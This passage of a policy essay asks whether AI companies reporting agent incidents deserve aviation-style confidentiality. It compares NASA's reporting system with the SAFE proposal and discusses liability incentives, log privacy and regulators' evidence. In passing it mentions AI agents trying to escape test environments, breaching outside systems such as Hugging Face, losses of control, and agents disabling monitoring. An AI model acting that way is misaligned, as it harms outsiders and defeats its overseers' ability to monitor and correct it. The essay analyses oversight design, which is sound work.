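According to ENR, employer groups argued that emphasising fines over assistance discourages employers from dealing with safety problems before they cause injuries. But weak enforcement also leaves gaps in the records. GAO found in 2021 that employers had filed no injury data for more than half of the workplaces that met the reporting criteria. Whether penalties encourage reporting depends on whether people are more afraid of being punished for what a report reveals or for failing to report.

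### How pilots report their own mistakes

Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, once flew through a corner of the controlled airspace around a busy airport. Another radio call had drowned out part of the controller's instruction, and Accascina heard permission to enter instead of an order to stay out. CircleID's *Safe for Whom?* includes Accascina's account of reporting the mistake to the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

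The FAA, which regulates American aviation, created the programme in 1975 but had NASA run it, because NASA can't punish pilots. The report form has a strip with the sender's name and contact details. NASA stamps the strip with the time, returns it as a receipt and keeps no copy. It then deletes anything else that could identify the people involved, and publishes what it learns. The FAA promises in *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) not to ask NASA for the reports or use them in enforcement.

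The FAA may still learn of the violation in another way, for instance from an air traffic controller. It can then find that the pilot broke a rule, but it won't impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if:

- the violation was inadvertent
- it involved no crime, accident or lack of competence
- the FAA hasn't found the pilot in violation during the previous five years
- the pilot can prove that the report went to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of when the pilot knew or should have known about it

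Confidentiality does not cover crimes or accidents. NASA passes reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the NTSB and the FAA, with the names attached. It advises people not to submit such reports to the system. The programme leaves every other reporting duty in place, so confidential reports add to the records that aviation law already requires.

### Should AI companies get the same protection?

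In August 2026 a coalition of more than 120 organisations, including Nvidia and Cisco, proposed a confidential exchange for incidents involving AI agents. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that members would send a first report within four business days and preserve the agent's prompts, tool calls and permissions. They would also report some near misses. The proposal, called SAFE, gives companies no legal protection for what they disclose.

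Its supporters cite NASA's system as their model, but the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) wrongly describes that system as designed to analyse and respond to flight accidents, which it excludes. A faithful copy would cover an agent that tried to leave its test environment and failed, but probably not the attack on Hugging Face, which harmed an outsider.

The American government has moved towards protecting companies. In October 2026, the Trump administration was relying on legal liability to enforce AI safety, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). That month, its AI task force said developers must disclose incidents immediately, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). By December, a memo was giving agencies 12 months to encourage voluntary reports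 of cyber threats by easing companies' liability (Stan, 2026, *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months to boost cyber threat*).

Becker's reasoning about offenders explains the appeal of this approach. Let r be the penalty a company expects if it reports an incident, h the penalty if someone else exposes it, and p the chance of that. A company that cares only about money reports when

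r < p × h

Suppose reporting an incident costs a company $1 million, exposure costs $10 million, and outsiders discover 4% of hidden incidents. Hiding an incident then costs $400,000 on average, so the company says nothing. Immunity would reduce the cost of reporting to zero, making it cheaper than silence. The advocacy group ARI's *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (2025) adds that AI incident databases without legal guarantees mostly collect incidents that have already attracted media attention.

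But a government can get the same report without granting immunity. If independent records raised the chance of discovery to 20%, silence would cost $2 million and reporting would again be cheaper. Justin Philip Flores, a reader who commented on Accascina's article, points out that air traffic controllers can see an aircraft whether or not its pilot reports anything, and argues that an oversight body has no similar advantage if it relies on AI companies to volunteer evidence. Outsiders do discover some incidents. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, the public learned of recent ones through independent research and disclosures by AI companies, companies that agents had breached, and government evaluators. But where outsiders can't see what happened, immunity is more dangerous, because the company can report what it expects others to find and keep quiet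 about the rest.

Companies also differ from pilots. A company may save money by running tests with weak safeguards, whereas a pilot who misheard an instruction gained nothing and could have died. Victims may also need to sue the company for compensation. California is using OpenAI's admission of more than 80 losses of control as evidence in its lawsuit. A rule like the FAA's would forbid this if the admission had come through a protected report. Once the FAA has found a violation, its waiver lapses for five years, so even a pilot can't rely on it repeatedly.

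The case for protecting an engineer who reports a problem is stronger than the case for protecting the employer. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) cites an EU aviation regulation that combines mandatory and voluntary reporting with removal of names and non-punitive treatment of reporters, and suggests a similar approach to the serious incidents that AI providers must report. A law could forbid a company to dismiss an engineer for an honest report while leaving the company liable for what the report describes.

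### Records can harm the people they describe

A log of a hiring decision also contains information about the applicant, and an agent's log may include whole emails from people who don't know the log exists. In the survey by Chappidi and colleagues, 41% of respondents said their organisation recorded information about users, and 29% said it recorded information about other organisations' employees. Only 18% saw possible reuse of the data as a concern.

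A record-keeping duty meant to reveal a company's conduct can also let its managers monitor staff. One respondent mentioned an "Orwellian feeling", and others described colleagues who became depressed or less active. A log that records which recruiter overrode the software, and how long the decision took, also measures productivity. If managers count the overrides, recruiters may stop making them, which would weaken the human check that the log is supposed to prove.

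Data protection law discourages long retention. Its common principles require organisations to collect only the personal data they need, use it for specified purposes and delete it when they no longer need it. The EU AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs leaves some room for both record-keeping and data protection, but people often misunderstand the rules. One respondent thought that the GDPR and other regulations require "endless retention" of business records, although the GDPR limits how long a company may keep personal data. Litigation can also extend retention. In 2025, a judge ordered OpenAI to keep chats that its users had deleted.

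Deleting data can also hurt the people it is meant to protect. Chappidi and colleagues cite a British case about police face recognition. To protect privacy, the system deleted the images of people it didn't recognise, which made its fairness harder to assess.

A short default retention period, with a hold after an incident, reduces the conflict. A company that screens 10,000 applicants a month has about 60,000 people's records if it deletes them after six months and 360,000 if it keeps them for three years, so a leak in the second case would expose six times as many people. Under a hold, the company stops deleting the relevant entries when someone complains, a regulator asks or an alert goes off. But a hold can't recover what the company has already deleted, so the rejected applicant who complained after eight months would still find nothing.

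Pseudonyms could help the rejected applicant. After six months the company would delete her name and résumé but keep a row with a code, her age band, the job, the software version and her score. Someone outside the company could keep the list that links codes to names. Or the company could use NASA's method, sending her the code with the rejection and keeping no record of whose code it is. She could then find her score two years later if she still had the email, but the company couldn't easily look her up.

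But the row would still identify her if she was the only applicant over 60 for that job. *Beyond Predictable Paths* recommends using categories broad enough that each contains many reports, and giving courts more detail than the public. Broad categories also hide patterns, though. A band for everyone over 40 couldn't show that the software rejects mainly those over 55. The paper also advises keeping narrative text out of standardised reports. That isn't an option for an agent's log, because most of the evidence in it is text.

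Some logs therefore have to stay detailed, and the remaining protection is to restrict who can open them. A company could admit only named investigators, bar managers from using the logs to judge staff, and record every access. Someone must then check the access records, as the Haga hospital case showed.

### Separating lessons from evidence

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, compared reporting systems in nine American industries, from nuclear power to health care. They found that few systems serve both learning and accountability because the two aims often require opposite designs, so a government that wants both may need separate systems. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, similarly warns against treating information sharing and incident reporting as the same thing.

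For AI, regulators could use automatic logs, approvals, alerts and legally required incident reports for enforcement. Voluntary accounts of near misses, and engineers' frank opinions about their causes, would go to a body that publishes the lessons but can't punish anyone. The protection should cover the account but not the facts in it. A regulator that found the same fault in the company's logs could still act, so a company couldn't shield an incident from enforcement by confessing it first.

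This arrangement works well for an engineer who notices that a hiring tool has started to score older applicants lower, but it would work less well for the largest AI developers. NASA can keep a pilot anonymous because there are many thousands of pilots. Only a handful of companies could have run 1,200 agents in one test, so removing the company's name from such a report would hide very little.

Engineers use an agent's log to find faults, and a regulator needs the same log to prove a breach. If the law shields the log from enforcement so that engineers can learn from it, the regulator loses its best evidence. But a company has a reason to record less when the log can be used against it. The log should stay open to enforcement, but then the law has to specify what the company must record.

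Somebody must also decide which incidents are too serious for the confidential channel. According to GovAI, California officials said the attack on Hugging Face didn't meet the state's threshold for a mandatory report. With a threshold that high, a company could treat a serious attack as a lesson for the industry and report it through the confidential channel. A test based on a plain fact, such as whether an agent entered someone else's system without permission, would leave less room for argument.

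The separation fails when the voluntary account is the only evidence. If agents disable a company's monitoring and never leave its network, there may be no log or outside witness, and a regulator that can't use the engineer's report can't prove anything. If the fault was accidental and harmed nobody, learning about it is worth losing the chance to punish. But if the company switched off the monitoring itself to save money, the promise not to use the report would protect the conduct that the logging duty was meant to expose.
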